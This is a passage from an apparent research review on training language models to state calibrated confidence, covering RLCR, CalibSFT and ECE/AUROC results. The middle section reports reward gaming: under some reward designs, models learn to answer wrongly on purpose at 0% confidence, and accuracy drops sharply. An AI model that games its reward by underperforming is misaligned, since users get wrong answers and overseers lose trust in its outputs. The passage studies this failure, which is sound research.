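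This shows that the reasoning contains enough information to do as well as the reported number, but not that the alternatives are the useful part. DeepSeek was prompted to keep re-evaluating its confidence, and in one published example the reasoning includes the remark "My confidence is high", which a reader could use directly. GPT-4o mini may also have been able to answer some of the questions itself. The two uncertainty measures were equally good at finding errors, but their rank correlation was only 0.57, so they were not the same signal. The stronger claim, that no information about uncertainty is available before the reasoning, is also hard to reconcile with the evidence in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* that a model's internal state predicts much of its confidence right after a short answer. An experiment that deleted only the alternatives from the reasoning, or only the remarks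 about confidence, would help to show which of them matters.

### Training models to report calibrated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning models rewards right answers and ignores stated confidence. Damani and colleagues subtracted a Brier penalty from that reward, in a method called RLCR. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is *y* − (*q* − *y*)². For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest at *q* = *p*, where it equals

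$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

The model therefore does best by reporting its true chance of success and by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Other combinations can train a model to give wrong answers deliberately. With the Brier penalty alone, a wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained Qwen2.5 3B this way, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four question sets. Doubling the penalty in RLCR changes the best expected reward to 2*p*² − *p*. This is negative when *p* is below one half, so on hard questions the model scores better with a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence, which earns zero. On a set of questions with some of the source texts missing, rewarding correctness alone gave 63% accuracy on easy questions and 21% on hard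 ones, while the doubled penalty gave 53% and 10%. With the single penalty, accuracy was almost unchanged.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, and tested it on that set and six others. They varied whether the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a probability.

| ECE | HotpotQA | Six other question sets |
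|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, with analysis | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLCR, without analysis | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR, with analysis | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The gains carried over only partly to new tasks. An ECE of 0.21 is less than half that of ordinary training but still large, and on unfamiliar tasks the model's confidences in rival answers still added up to more than 100%. The analysis helped in both cases, but much less than changing the reward did.

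RLCR also doesn't always improve how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. On HotpotQA, it raised AUROC from the base model's 0.54 to 0.69. But when Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3 8B in mathematics in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, ECE fell and AUROC did not rise. They attribute this to the narrow range of confidences that models report. Reinforcement learning can reward only the values that a model produces, and before training fewer than 5% of the confidences were below 50%. After training, the model's accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only about 10 points lower.

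Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a supervised training stage before the reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own label. If 60% of the answers are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The training set contains equally many examples of every target value, so the model learns to use the whole scale. The model learns confidence from all the answers but reasoning only from the right ones. Over 16 test sets, this stage improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods, while accuracy stayed similar. It also worked with other model families and confidence formats.

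A training method can work in several formats without producing a model that stays calibrated when the prompt changes after training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports better calibration for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B with a method called DCPO, but it used the same request for a confidence in training and testing. The RLCR results without analysis are more informative because the researchers changed the instructions after the model had learned to write an analysis first. About four fifths of the reduction in ECE remained, both on HotpotQA and on the other question sets. But the change in instructions was mild. A harder test would reword the request for a confidence, change its scale and move the answer into the user's turn, all without retraining the model.
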